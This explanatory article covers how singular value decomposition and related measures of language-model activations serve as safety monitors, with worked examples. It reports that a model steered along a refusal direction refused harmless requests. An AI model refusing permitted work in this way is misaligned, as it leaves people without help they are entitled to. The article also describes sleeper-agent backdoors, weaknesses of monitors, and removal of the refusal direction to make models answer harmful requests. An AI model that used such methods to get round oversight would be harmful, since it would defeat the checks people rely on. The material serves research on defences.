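# Singular value decomposition of activations for interpretable safety monitoring of language models

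## What are activations, and how does a singular value decomposition break them into directions?

Singular value decomposition (SVD) is a linear algebra operation that breaks a table of numbers into a ranked set of perpendicular directions. AI safety researchers apply it to activations, the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes text. A monitor can use the resulting directions as axes, measure where a new prompt's activations fall on them, and raise an alarm when the position is similar to that of known harmful prompts. The problems such monitors try to detect include harmful requests, false answers and behaviours that stay hidden until a trigger appears.

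The method is one form of activation monitoring. Most activation monitoring instead uses a probe, a small classifier trained on labelled examples. The SVD needs no labels to find its directions. This is much of its appeal, but it also means that nobody can be sure in advance that the directions have anything to do with danger.

### From text to hidden states

A language model predicts the next piece of a text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, give an example in which the surname Dursley breaks into "D", "urs" and "ley". Each token receives a vector, a list of d numbers, from a lookup table. The model then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. A layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from earlier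 tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes the result at a single position. Both parts add to the vector that was already there. For token i at layer l,

h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + f(i, l),

where a is the output of attention and f that of the feed-forward network. The vector h is the token's hidden state, or activation, at that layer. Researchers call the running sum from the first layer to the last the residual stream. After the final layer the model multiplies the last token's hidden state by one more matrix and converts the result into probabilities for the next token.

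Each layer adds its output to a running sum, so whatever it adds along some direction stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Linear algebra is well suited to breaking sums of vectors into parts.

*Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (Saglam, Kassianik et al., 2025) studies eleven open models whose hidden states range in size from 768 numbers (the smallest GPT-2, from 2019) to 5,120 (Mistral Small 3, from 2025). One of them, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per hidden state, so a prompt of 100 tokens produces 3,200 hidden states, or about 13 million numbers.

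The usual way to cut this down is to pick one layer and keep only the hidden state of each prompt's last token. Each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last one can draw on the whole prompt. Saglam and colleagues recorded this state just before the model generated its first token, and stacked the results into an activation matrix with one row per text and one column per coordinate. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) instead averages over all the tokens of a prompt. On long inputs, that average may barely reflect a short harmful passage among thousands of harmless tokens.

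### The decomposition

Call the activation matrix A, with N rows (prompts) and d columns (coordinates). The SVD writes it as a product of three matrices:

A = U S Vᵀ.

The columns of V are the singular directions v₁, v₂, and so on. They are vectors of length one in activation space, each perpendicular to all the others. S is zero except on its diagonal, which holds the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0. These values rank the directions. U has one row per prompt. Multiplying its entry for prompt i and direction k by σₖ gives the projection score, which is how far that prompt's hidden state extends along vₖ.

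The first singular direction is also the unit vector v that maximises the sum of the squared dot products between v and the rows of A, and that maximum is σ₁². The second maximises the same sum among unit vectors perpendicular to the first, and each later direction does so among those perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The number of directions with a non-zero singular value can't exceed the smaller of N and d, so 200 prompts from a model with 4,096 coordinates give at most 200. Keeping only the first k directions gives the closest approximation to A, in total squared error, that any k directions can provide.

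The directions are not unique and can be unstable, which causes trouble in practice. Each direction's sign is arbitrary because flipping the signs of both vₖ and the matching column of U leaves the product unchanged. If two singular values are equal, any perpendicular pair of vectors in the plane spanned by their directions works equally well. If the values are nearly equal, a slightly different set of prompts can rotate the directions substantially.

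Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the average row from every row of the matrix, then does the same calculation. If X is the centred matrix, its covariance matrix is XᵀX/(N−1). Substituting the decomposition of X gives V S² Vᵀ/(N−1), so the principal components are the singular directions of X, and the variance along the k-th is σₖ²/(N−1).

That one step can change the ranking completely. Here is an invented case with four prompts and only two coordinates, where v = (1, 1)/√2 and w = (1, −1)/√2:

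| Prompt | Hidden state | Along v | Along w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (7, 3) | 7.07 | 2.83 |
| 2 | (3, 7) | 7.07 | −2.83 |
| 3 | (6, 6) | 8.49 | 0 |
| 4 | (4, 4) | 5.66 | 0 |

Without centring, v ranks first. Its squared scores add up to 204, against 16 for w, so v has 93% of the total. Its sum is so large because v points towards the average hidden state, (5, 5). Subtracting that average reduces the sum for v to 4 and leaves the sum for w at 16, so w now ranks first, with 80% of the total. If prompt 1 is harmful and prompt 2 is its harmless twin, the direction that distinguishes them is w, which ranked last before centring. The survey *Interpretation Meets Safety* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025) lists both PCA and SVD as ways to uncover axes responsible for unsafe behaviour. The two methods can pick out different axes in the same data, so a claim about "the top direction" means little unless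 the reader knows whether the matrix was centred.

### Monitors, probes and thresholds

A safety monitor runs alongside a deployed model to detect harmful requests or behaviour. It computes a score for each input. If the score is above a threshold, the monitor triggers an action, such as a refusal or a closer check by a system that uses more compute.

The linear probe is the simplest monitor that reads hidden states. Given a hidden state z, it computes

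score = w₀ + w · z,

where the number w₀ and the vector w come from training on examples that carry labels such as "harmful" and "harmless". A further function squeezes the score into a probability. The vector w is also a direction in activation space, so at run time a probe and a singular direction do the same thing, a dot product. They differ in origin. Training picks w because it separates the labels; the SVD picks v₁ because much of the matrix lies along it. A distinction that matters a great deal for safety may take up very little of the matrix, and then the two directions have no reason to agree.

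A linear probe can generally separate any two groups of examples perfectly when there are fewer examples than coordinates, even if the groups were drawn at random. Saglam and colleagues therefore dropped two subject areas with fewer than 4,000 texts each from their study. Performance on the training data is no evidence that a probe works in such cases, so researchers test probes on data they held back. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026), for example, trains and tests each probe five times, using four fifths of the data for training and the remaining fifth for testing each time.

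The usual summary of such a test is the AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a random harmful example a higher score than a random harmless one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means chance. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it is useful for comparing detectors but a poor guide to how a detector will behave in use. That depends on the true positive rate (the share of harmful inputs it flags) and the false positive rate (the share of harmless inputs it flags) at the chosen threshold. Suppose 100 exchanges in a million are harmful, and a monitor catches 90 of them with a false positive rate of 1%. It also flags about 10,000 harmless exchanges, so fewer than 1% of the exchanges it flags are harmful.

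*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers chose the threshold that minimised a weighted combination of missed attacks and false alarms, giving the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic. Attackers' requests look very much like those of professional network defenders, who are valuable users to keep.

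### Why read hidden states when the text is there?

Developers monitor activations mostly because it is cheap. A second language model can judge every conversation, but Anthropic calculated that using Claude 3.5 Haiku as a filter for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet. The monitored model computes its hidden states anyway, so a probe adds little more than a dot product. Kramár and colleagues report that their best probes performed about as well as a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

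There is also some evidence that hidden states hold information that a reader of the text misses. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) is an Anthropic paper on defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. It found that probes and text classifiers seem to pick up complementary signals, so combining them can be more robust than using either alone.

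Text monitoring is still useful. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones until they redesigned the probes, and that their techniques did little against attackers who adapt to the monitor. They used a cascade in which the probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a language model. The cascade sent fewer than 10% of cases to the language model and missed fewer attacks than the language model alone, although the error bars were wide.

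### The assumption underneath

Reading a concept off a hidden state with a dot product works only if the concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that high-level concepts, such as factuality or harmfulness, generally correspond to such directions.

Saglam and colleagues offer fairly good evidence for a version of it. They took abstracts from six scientific fields and tested whether a flat boundary could separate the hidden states of each pair of fields. In the later layers, most pairs separated perfectly, and the usual exception was computer science and electrical engineering. Most other pairs stayed highly separable even after the researchers masked words up to the 50–60% mark on their word-frequency scale, so the result does not depend on a few telltale words. Adding a one-sentence instruction of about 15 tokens to reason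 step by step also moved the hidden states of otherwise identical questions into a separable region.

Separability is a weaker property than the hypothesis needs, though, because in thousands of dimensions a flat boundary may exist without any single direction carrying the concept. Another experiment in the same paper gives more direct evidence. The researchers took the difference between the average hidden states of two groups and added it to the last token's state. Moving the state along this one direction reliably made the model answer step by step.

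The hypothesis has known exceptions. The standard example is the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle (Engels et al., 2025). The circle keeps Sunday next to Monday, which a line running from Monday to Sunday would not, but it takes two directions to represent. An SVD can still find the plane containing the circle, but neither of the two axes it returns would mean anything alone. Oldfield and colleagues take such exceptions as a reason to go beyond linear probes. Their classifier adds terms that multiply coordinates together, and it gained up to 10% in accuracy over a linear probe for certain models and categories of harmful prompt.

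The hypothesis doesn't guarantee that the SVD will give harmfulness a prominent axis of its own. Harmfulness could have a direction that contributes so little to the matrix that it ranks 300th, or one that isn't perpendicular to a stronger concept's direction, in which case the SVD's perpendicular axes would mix the two.

### What developers run today

AI companies now use activation probes in deployed language models. Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the deployment of misuse probes in public versions of Gemini. Cunningham and colleagues describe a system in which a linear probe screens every exchange and escalates suspicious ones to a stronger second stage. When they ran it in the background on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for an earlier system. Anthropic says it adds about 1% more computation. Fortune (2026) reported in February that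 Anthropic was deploying probes to flag misuse of Claude in real time. SC Media, citing the system card for Anthropic's later Fable model, describes the same two-stage arrangement for cybersecurity. OpenAI writes in its GPT-5.6 system card that it serves two versions of the model, Sol and Terra, with "activation classifiers" that can stop an unsafe answer while the model is generating it.

All of these are classifiers. None of the descriptions mentions singular directions, so the record of probes in production isn't evidence for the SVD, though some developers may use singular directions without saying so.

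### Few labels, and alarms with reasons

Probes already work at scale, but one reason to use singular directions is that they may need few labels. Examples of the worst behaviours are rare, and there are none for behaviours that nobody has observed yet. The SVD finds directions without labels, so people need labels only to choose which direction to monitor and where to set the threshold.

However, probes have made progress on the same problem. Anthropic built defection probes for "sleeper agents", models that its researchers had trained to turn harmful on a hidden trigger. The probes were trained on generic pairs, such as a question about whether the model is doing something dangerous, answered once with yes and once with no. The pairs contained nothing about the trigger or the harmful behaviour, but the probes still reached AUROC scores above 99%. A hidden goal that nobody planted might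 not show up so clearly. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) argues that probes can work with few positive examples. If that holds up, the SVD would save fewer labels.

The other hope is that operators can explain the monitor's alarms. Oldfield and colleagues have the same goal for their classifier, which lets a user trace a decision to specific combinations of neurons, whereas a small neural network used as a probe would be a black box. With an SVD, each hidden state is exactly the sum of its components along the singular directions, so an operator can see which components pushed a prompt over the alarm threshold and find other prompts that score high on them. An explanation also requires that a person can say what those directions represent, and that the directions keep that meaning on new prompts and in the next version of the model, but the SVD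 guarantees neither.

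## How does projection show which directions an input activates, and by how much?

Almost every input has a non-zero projection score on every singular direction, so an input is said to "activate" a direction when its score there is large. Whether a score is large depends on the comparison used. Researchers use several, and two of them can give nearly opposite rankings of the same directions.

### From a hidden state to an alarm

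Some of the work happens once, before deployment. The developer runs a calibration set of N inputs through the model, averages their hidden states, subtracts the average from each, and decomposes the resulting matrix. The monitor needs three things from this: the calibration mean m, the directions vₖ, and the standard deviation of the calibration scores along each direction, which is σₖ/√(N−1). For every new input, it then goes through these steps:

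1. Run the model and record the hidden state h at the chosen layer and token.
2. Subtract the calibration mean, leaving x = h − m.
3. Take the dot product of x with each direction, sₖ = vₖ · x. These are the projection scores.
4. Convert the scores into whichever reading the monitor uses.
5. Compare the reading with a threshold, and raise an alarm if it is higher.

Step 2 matters little for a monitor that thresholds one raw score. Skipping it adds the same constant, vₖ · m, to every input's score, so the developer can shift the threshold by that amount. Step 2 does matter for readings that divide by the vector's length, because h and x have different lengths.

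A simple way to choose the threshold is to measure how harmless inputs score. *Reactivating Alignment* (2026) describes a jailbreak defence that projects hidden states onto a direction associated with refusals and sets the threshold two standard deviations above the mean score of harmless prompts. About 97.5% of harmless prompts should then pass if their scores roughly follow a bell curve.

A threshold can give more false alarms on new data than on the data used to set it. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) tested trained probes on answers from Qwen2.5-32B, an open model. They set one probe's threshold to give 5% false alarms on the calibration data, and it gave 19% on the test data. With a target of 1%, it gave 3.9%. A text classifier, Qwen3Guard, gave 5.6% with a target of 5%. Thresholds on singular directions also come from calibration data, so they may have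 the same problem, though these results are for probes.

### A worked example

Take an invented model whose hidden states have only three coordinates. There are 101 calibration inputs, with mean (1, 1, 1). The decomposition gives these directions and singular values:

- v₁ = (0.6, 0.8, 0), with σ₁ = 40
- v₂ = (−0.8, 0.6, 0), with σ₂ = 4
- v₃ = (0, 0, 1), with σ₃ = 2

Since √(101 − 1) = 10, the standard deviations are 4, 0.4 and 0.2.

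A new input has the hidden state (5, 5, 2). Subtracting the mean leaves x = (4, 4, 1), and the scores are

s₁ = 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 4 + 0 × 1 = 5.6

s₂ = −0.8 × 4 + 0.6 × 4 + 0 × 1 = −0.8

s₃ = 0 × 4 + 0 × 4 + 1 × 1 = 1.

The squared length of x is 16 + 16 + 1 = 33. The squared scores, 31.36, 0.64 and 1, also add up to 33, as they must when the directions are perpendicular, have length one and span the whole space. Here are four readings of the same three scores, with ‖x‖ for the length of x:

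| Reading | Formula | v₁ | v₂ | v₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw projection score | sₖ | 5.6 | −0.8 | 1 |
| Cosine similarity | sₖ / ‖x‖ | 0.97 | −0.14 | 0.17 |
| Energy share | sₖ² / ‖x‖² | 95% | 2% | 3% |
| Standardised score | sₖ / standard deviation | 1.4 | −2 | 5 |

This input is almost entirely about v₁ by the first three readings, but by the fourth, its score on v₁ is the least unusual of the three. Calibration inputs vary so much along v₁ that a score of 5.6, the largest here, is only 1.4 standard deviations from the average. If the scores follow a bell curve, about one input in six lies at least that far out. Calibration inputs hardly vary along v₃, so a score of 1 there is five standard deviations out, which almost never happens by chance.

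The fifth reading is the part of the activation outside the kept directions. If the monitor keeps only v₁ and v₂, the squared length of this part is 33 − 31.36 − 0.64 = 1, so its length is 1, compared with a typical 0.2 for the calibration inputs.

### Choosing among the readings

The raw score is enough for comparing inputs on a single direction at a single layer. It is unreliable for comparing across layers because hidden states in the standard design tend to grow in norm with depth, as Llorente-Saguer (2026) notes in *The Geometry of Harmful Intent*. For example, a score of 5 could be large at layer 3 and small at layer 30.

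Cosine similarity removes the effect of length. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) uses it to compare the hidden state at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B with a harm direction learned for that layer. For harmful prompts, the cosine is near zero up to about layer 8, rises through the middle layers, and reaches roughly 0.4 or more in the late ones. For harmless prompts, it averages near zero throughout. A cosine of 0.4 is large for vectors with 4,096 coordinates, since two random vectors of that size rarely have a cosine above 0.05. But the share of the hidden state's squared length that lies along the harm direction is the square of the cosine, which is only 16%.

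Measures that ignore length can also make an ordinary input look the same as an unusual one. In the invented model, an input at (1.4, 1.4, 1.1) lies in the same direction from the mean as (5, 5, 2), at a tenth of the distance. It has the same cosines and energy shares, but its standardised scores are only 0.14, −0.2 and 0.5, so it is a very ordinary input. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) compares six strategies, some of which score a prompt by its signed projection and others by its angle to the direction.

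The energy share is the square of the cosine. The shares over all the directions add up to 100%, so an operator can say that 95% of this input's squared distance from the average lies along v₁. But the share doesn't show whether the input is unusual, because it only compares the directions of one input with each other. Squaring also removes the cosine's sign. *DOG-DPO* (Zhang, Nian and colleagues, 2026) also uses squared scores, but to select examples for safety training. On directions specific to one dataset, it gives less weight to examples that are atypical of that dataset, whereas a monitor should flag them.

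Standardised scores help a monitor detect unusual inputs by showing whether the model's hidden state is one that harmless inputs seldom produce. The two-standard-deviation rule in *Reactivating Alignment* already amounts to using standardised scores, since a raw threshold at the mean plus two standard deviations is the same as a threshold of 2 on the standardised score.

The leftover length comes from work on image classifiers. *ViM* (2022) uses it to detect pictures unlike the training images, assuming that ordinary inputs lie close to the space spanned by the main directions. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) writes the leftover part as RRᵀ(h − o), where the columns of R are the discarded directions. The origin o is a point computed from the classifier's final layer, but a monitor like the one described here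 would use the calibration mean instead.

In the invented model, the leftover length reveals the anomaly because v₃ is the only direction left over. A real monitor that keeps 10 of 4,096 directions combines the other 4,086 into a single leftover length, so a five-fold deviation along one weak direction can be hidden by larger scores on the others. Even if the leftover length triggers an alarm, the operator can't tell from it which direction was responsible.

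### Adding up the standardised scores

A monitor can combine the standardised scores into one number by squaring and adding them. The result is the square of a much older quantity, the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the centre of a cloud of data while allowing for the cloud's shape. If C is the covariance matrix of the calibration set, the definition is

D² = xᵀ C⁻¹ x.

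The decomposition gives C = V S² Vᵀ/(N−1). If no singular value is zero, inverting this gives C⁻¹ = (N−1) V S⁻² Vᵀ. The product Vᵀx is the list of projection scores, so

D² = Σ (N−1) sₖ²/σₖ² = Σ (sₖ / standard deviation of direction k)².

Brereton and Lloyd (2016) state the same result for principal components in *Re‐evaluating the role of the Mahalanobis distance measure*. In the worked example, D² = 1.96 + 4 + 25 = 30.96, so D is about 5.6. If the calibration inputs follow a three-dimensional bell curve, fewer than one harmless input in 10,000 would lie that far out.

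Mahalanobis distance can differ greatly from ordinary distance even with two coordinates. *The Mahalanobis distance* (De Maesschalck, Jouan-Rimbaud and Massart, 2000), a chemistry tutorial, compares two points at nearly equal ordinary distances from the centre of their data, 2.35 and 2.41. Their Mahalanobis distances are 2.21 and 0.95, because the second point lies along the direction in which the data spread out and the first lies off it.

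D² is a sum over directions, so an operator can also see how much each direction contributes. In the example, v₃ supplies 25 of the 30.96, or 81%, although its energy share is 3%. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) splits a related score by layer instead of by direction. That score measures how the hidden state changes between layers and treats the coordinates as uncorrelated. Jailbreaks stood out most in early layers, plainly harmful content in middle layers, and backdoors (behaviours that stay hidden until a trigger appears) in late layers.

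Several recent language model monitors use the distance. *TrajGuard* (2026) calculates the distance from each hidden state to a cloud of harmless examples and to a cloud of malicious ones. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, combined the distance with a safety classifier and a measure of how improbable the text is. This raised the share of unfamiliar failures caught from 39% to 45%. The modest gain suggests that many failures don't look unusual by either measure.

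### What disappears with the weak directions

The equality holds only if the sum includes every direction. If the monitor keeps only v₁ and v₂ in the worked example, the sum falls from 30.96 to 5.96. Roughly one harmless input in twenty scores that high, so a threshold high enough to be useful would miss this input. Dropping v₃ removes the direction in which the input is most unusual, even though v₁ and v₂ account for 99.75% of the total squared singular values.

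There is experimental evidence for this effect, though from image classifiers. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, trained a network to sort pictures into ten classes and then tested whether Mahalanobis distances on its 512 internal coordinates could detect photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the classes. They got the following results with different sets of principal components:

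| Components used | AUROC for detecting house numbers |
|---|---|
| All 512 | 0.939 |
| 1 to 9 | 0.881 |
| 10 to 512 | 0.941 |

The first nine directions accounted for about 70% of the variance. A simple classifier that used only those nine sorted the pictures with 94.1% accuracy, matching one that used all 512. Using only the other 503 gave 20.5% accuracy. Those 503 directions were nearly useless for the network's own task, but detecting strange inputs depended entirely on them.

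This may not carry over to language models. Llorente-Saguer found that a detector using only the first principal component did better than versions with two, three or four, at every layer of six small models. The comparison stopped at four components and didn't test the weak ones, so it doesn't directly contradict the earlier point. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) describes a full Mahalanobis distance and a variant that would miss v₃ because it uses only the top components.

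Keeping every direction causes a different problem when there are fewer calibration inputs than coordinates. Some directions then have a standard deviation of zero, and dividing by it is impossible. Using only the directions with non-zero standard deviations avoids the division by zero, but it can give every calibration input the same Mahalanobis distance. With 200 calibration inputs and 4,096 coordinates, the centred matrix normally has 199 non-zero singular values, and every calibration input then has a distance of √(199²/200), or about 14.1. Because the distance can't distinguish a typical calibration input from an odd one, the developer has to set the threshold on other inputs.

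A common remedy is shrinkage, which in its simplest form adds a constant to every variance. *TrajGuard* applies covariance shrinkage in a PCA-reduced space for numerical stability. In the worked example, adding 0.21 to each variance leaves the standardised score on v₁ at 1.4 but lowers the one on v₃ from 5 to 2. Shrinkage reduces the effect of noise in the weak directions, but it also weakens real signals there. Choosing how many directions to keep therefore involves a trade-off, which the next section discusses.

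### Which way is positive?

The sign of a singular direction is arbitrary, so the same data can yield either vₖ or −vₖ. *Resolving the Sign Ambiguity in the Singular Value Decomposition* (Bro, Acar and Kolda, 2007) gives an example in which two standard MATLAB routines return opposite signs for three of the four directions of one small matrix. Removing a few outliers can also flip signs. If a routine recalculation flips v₃, a monitor that raises an alarm when s₃ > 0.5 would start flagging the inputs that used to score below −0.5.

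Reversing a direction's sign doesn't change energy shares, leftover lengths or Mahalanobis distances, because they square the scores. Raw scores and cosines change sign with the direction, so the developer needs a convention for choosing it. Bro and colleagues choose the sign that makes the direction point the same way as most of the data. They acknowledge that this may not determine the sign for centred data, which point about equally both ways.

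If a few labelled examples are available, we can use class means to choose the sign of vₖ. Let m₊ be the average hidden state of known harmful prompts and m₋ that of harmless ones. If vₖ · (m₊ − m₋) is negative, we replace vₖ with −vₖ. A higher score then means further along vₖ in the direction of the harmful average.

Suppose the harmful prompts in the worked example average (2, 2, 0.4) and the harmless ones average (1, 1, 1), like the calibration set. The difference, (1, 1, −0.6), has a dot product of −0.6 with v₃, so v₃ becomes (0, 0, −1). The score of the input (5, 5, 2) on this direction then changes from 1 to −1. The score is still five standard deviations from the mean, but on the opposite side from the harmful prompts, so a monitor for anything unusual would flag the input and a monitor for known harms would not.

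The rule is less reliable when the classes barely differ along a direction. Along v₂, they differ by 0.2, and the standard deviation is 0.4. If harmful prompts vary as much as calibration inputs do, the average of four harmful prompts has a standard error of 0.2, so the sign could easily be wrong.

Arbitrary signs can also produce spurious findings. Llorente-Saguer measures the angle between a prompt's hidden state and the first principal component of 200 safe prompts. Harmful prompts have a larger average angle than safe ones in the Qwen3.5 model (1.80 radians against 1.17) and a smaller one in Qwen2.5 (1.34 against 1.82). The paper presents this as a reversal between the two model families, but it may result from the sign the software happened to give the component. The paper's definition fixes the component's length but not its sign, and flipping the sign turns every angle θ into π − θ.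 The Qwen2.5 averages would then be 1.80 for harmful prompts and 1.32 for safe ones, almost the same pattern as in Qwen3.5. The detector works with either sign because it scores how far an angle is from the safe average, whether above or below it.

### Running cost

Projecting onto k directions in a model with d coordinates takes k × d multiplications per token. Accounting for the mean adds only one subtraction per direction, because the developer can compute vₖ · m in advance and subtract it from vₖ · h. Standardising adds no computation per token if the developer divides each direction by its standard deviation in advance. Cosines, energy shares and the leftover length also require the length of x, which takes another d multiplications regardless of the number of directions.

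Computing scores for ten directions takes 40,960 multiplications in Llama 3.1 8B, whose activations have 4,096 coordinates. The model does roughly one multiplication per parameter for each token, or 8 billion, which is about 200,000 times as many. Even a full Mahalanobis distance over all 4,096 directions takes about 17 million, or 0.2% of the model's work per token. A monitor that reads only the last token of each prompt does this computation once per prompt.

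Oldfield and colleagues tested a linear probe with 5,377 parameters (one direction plus a constant) and a small neural network with 1.38 million, about as many as 257 directions. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) counts each multiplication and its accompanying addition as two operations, as most papers do, so projecting onto k directions takes about 2kd operations. Guan and colleagues estimate that Qwen3Guard needs about 760,000 times as many operations as one of their probes. This ratio holds only if the probe reuses hidden states that the model has already computed. If the developer has to run the text through another model to get them, most of the reduction in computation is lost.

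The number of multiplications also understates the delay in a small system. Llorente-Saguer timed the scoring step at 0.43 milliseconds on a laptop graphics card, compared with 20.7 milliseconds for a run of the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The step takes about 2% as long as the run, even though it involves only a single dot product of 896 multiplications and a few further operations, so most of that time is probably the fixed overhead of starting a calculation.

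## Which activations should be decomposed, and how many directions kept?

The same model and prompts can give quite different singular directions depending on whether the developer decomposes a matrix whose rows are hidden states, differences between hidden states, or something else.

### Five matrices

Safety researchers have decomposed at least five kinds of matrix:

- Raw hidden states, with one row per prompt. The first direction tends to point towards the average hidden state, which reflects what all the prompts have in common.
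- Centred hidden states, as in PCA. The first direction is now the one along which the prompts vary most, and the reason may be their topic, language or length as easily as their harmfulness.
- Differences between paired prompts. Each row is the hidden state of a harmful prompt minus that of a benign one, so anything the two share cancels out. The jailbreak detector JBShield uses differences of this kind.
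- The shift produced by fine-tuning. The developer runs the same texts through the model before and after further training and compares the hidden states. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) decomposes the differences directly. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, fit a matrix W that maps the old hidden states to the new ones as closely as possible, then decompose W − I, where I is the identity matrix.
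- Differences between two models' weights, which require no prompts. *LoX* (2025) decomposes the changes that safety training makes to a model's weight matrices.

Pan and colleagues compared two of these in a Llama 3.1 8B model they had trained to refuse jailbreaks. They used single directions to predict whether the model would refuse a prompt. In the later layers, the top direction of the fine-tuning shift was highly accurate. Directions taken from the hidden states failed, even when the researchers picked the best of several. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports a similar weakness in PCA, which did worse than most alternatives at detecting concepts in a recent benchmark and generally trails simple methods that use labels.

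### When the top direction is the difference of means

For paired differences, we can work out exactly what the SVD finds. Let D be a matrix with N rows, each a harmful hidden state minus its benign partner. Let m be the average row and C the covariance matrix of the rows, dividing by N. Each row is m plus a deviation from m, and the deviations add up to zero, so the cross terms vanish and

DᵀD = N(mmᵀ + C).

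For a unit vector v, the sum of squared dot products with the rows is therefore

N[(m · v)² + vᵀCv].

The first term measures how far harmful prompts lie from benign ones along v on average. The second is the variance of the pairs' differences around that average. The top singular direction maximises the sum of the two terms, and either term can make that sum large.

The vector m is the average harmful hidden state minus the average benign one, so it points in the difference-of-means direction. Multiplying m by mmᵀ + C gives ‖m‖²m + Cm, so this direction is a singular direction of D only if Cm is a multiple of m, say λm. It ranks first if ‖m‖² + λ is larger than the variance along every direction perpendicular to m. Both conditions hold if every pair differs by the same vector, which makes C zero, or if the differences vary equally in all directions.

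In a two-coordinate example, the differences have a standard deviation of 3 along the first axis and 1 along the second, and m lies along the second axis.

| Length of m | Total along first axis | Total along second axis | Top direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 + 9 = 9 | 4 + 1 = 5 | First axis |
| 4 | 0 + 9 = 9 | 16 + 1 = 17 | Second axis |

When m has length 2, the top direction captures none of the difference between the classes, although the second axis would make a very good detector. If the differences are normally distributed, the harmful prompt scores higher than its partner in about 98% of pairs along the second axis, compared with 50% along the first. The second axis becomes the top direction once m is longer than √8, or about 2.8.

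The top direction can also be a mixture of the high-variance axis and the difference of means. If m is (2, 2), which is 45° from the first axis, the top direction is halfway between the two, 22.5° from the first axis.

Centring D makes things worse because it removes m and leaves only C, so the top direction is the first axis however long m is. Standard PCA software centres automatically, so a developer who passes it a matrix of differences may discard m, which the pairs were meant to reveal. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework, includes a variant of PCA that avoids this by subtracting each pair's midpoint from both members. Each pair then gives two rows, one equal to half the difference and the other to its negative. These rows already average zero, so centring changes nothing, and the directions are the same as those from an uncentred SVD of D. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent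 Misalignment* (2026) centres the differences but keeps their mean separately.

Pairing harmful and benign prompts carefully helps the SVD, because C depends on the pairing, but it doesn't affect m. If the two prompts in a pair share a topic, most of the variation due to topic cancels. If the pairs are random, C contains the variation of both classes.

### Variance and relevance

The directions with the most variance are therefore not necessarily the most relevant to safety. *Fresh in memory* (2025) gives a real example of a signal with little variance, though from outside safety. A linear probe could tell from a model's hidden states which of two datasets it had trained on more recently, but the two datasets overlapped completely on a plot of the first two principal components. Those components explained less than 7% and 6% of the variance, and the first ten together explained less than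 30%, so the signal was in one of the many weaker directions.

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, compared the methods on steering, which means adding a direction to a model's hidden states to change its behaviour. They used a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model and multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours. The difference of means had the highest accuracy on all seven. For refusal, the results were:

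| Source of the direction | Accuracy after steering |
|---|---|
| Difference of means | 90% |
| Trained classifier | 80% |
| First principal component of hidden states | 66% |
| First principal component of differences | 64% |

In a plot for another behaviour, corrigibility, the two classes differed along a direction nearly perpendicular to the one PCA found. The answer letters may be the reason. Each pair repeated one question with two different letters at the end. If the desired answer was A in some pairs and B in others, the differences would point in opposite directions along any axis that distinguishes the letters. This would add nothing to m but a lot to C, so an uncentred SVD could fail too. It would also explain why the two versions of PCA gave the correct answers average probabilities within half a percentage point of each other for every behaviour.

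Im and Li also prove that the difference of means is the best single steering vector for moving negative examples onto their positive partners, measured by squared error. A monitor needs a direction along which the classes overlap as little as possible, which also depends on how much each class varies. The difference of means is therefore a sensible baseline for a monitor, but it may not be the best direction.

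### The refusal direction

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) is the standard reference for the difference of means. For each of 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues averaged the hidden states of 128 harmful instructions and subtracted the average for 128 harmless ones.

They then tested whether the models use this direction. They removed it by replacing every hidden state x with x − r(r · x), where r is the unit vector along the direction. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but with the direction removed they refused far fewer and produced unsafe answers. When the direction was added instead, one model refused even to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga "can be dangerous".

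Building the removal into the weights raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded against Qwen 7B from 7% to 79%. Against Llama-2 7B, the success rate reached only 23% with the model's default safety instructions, but 80% without them.

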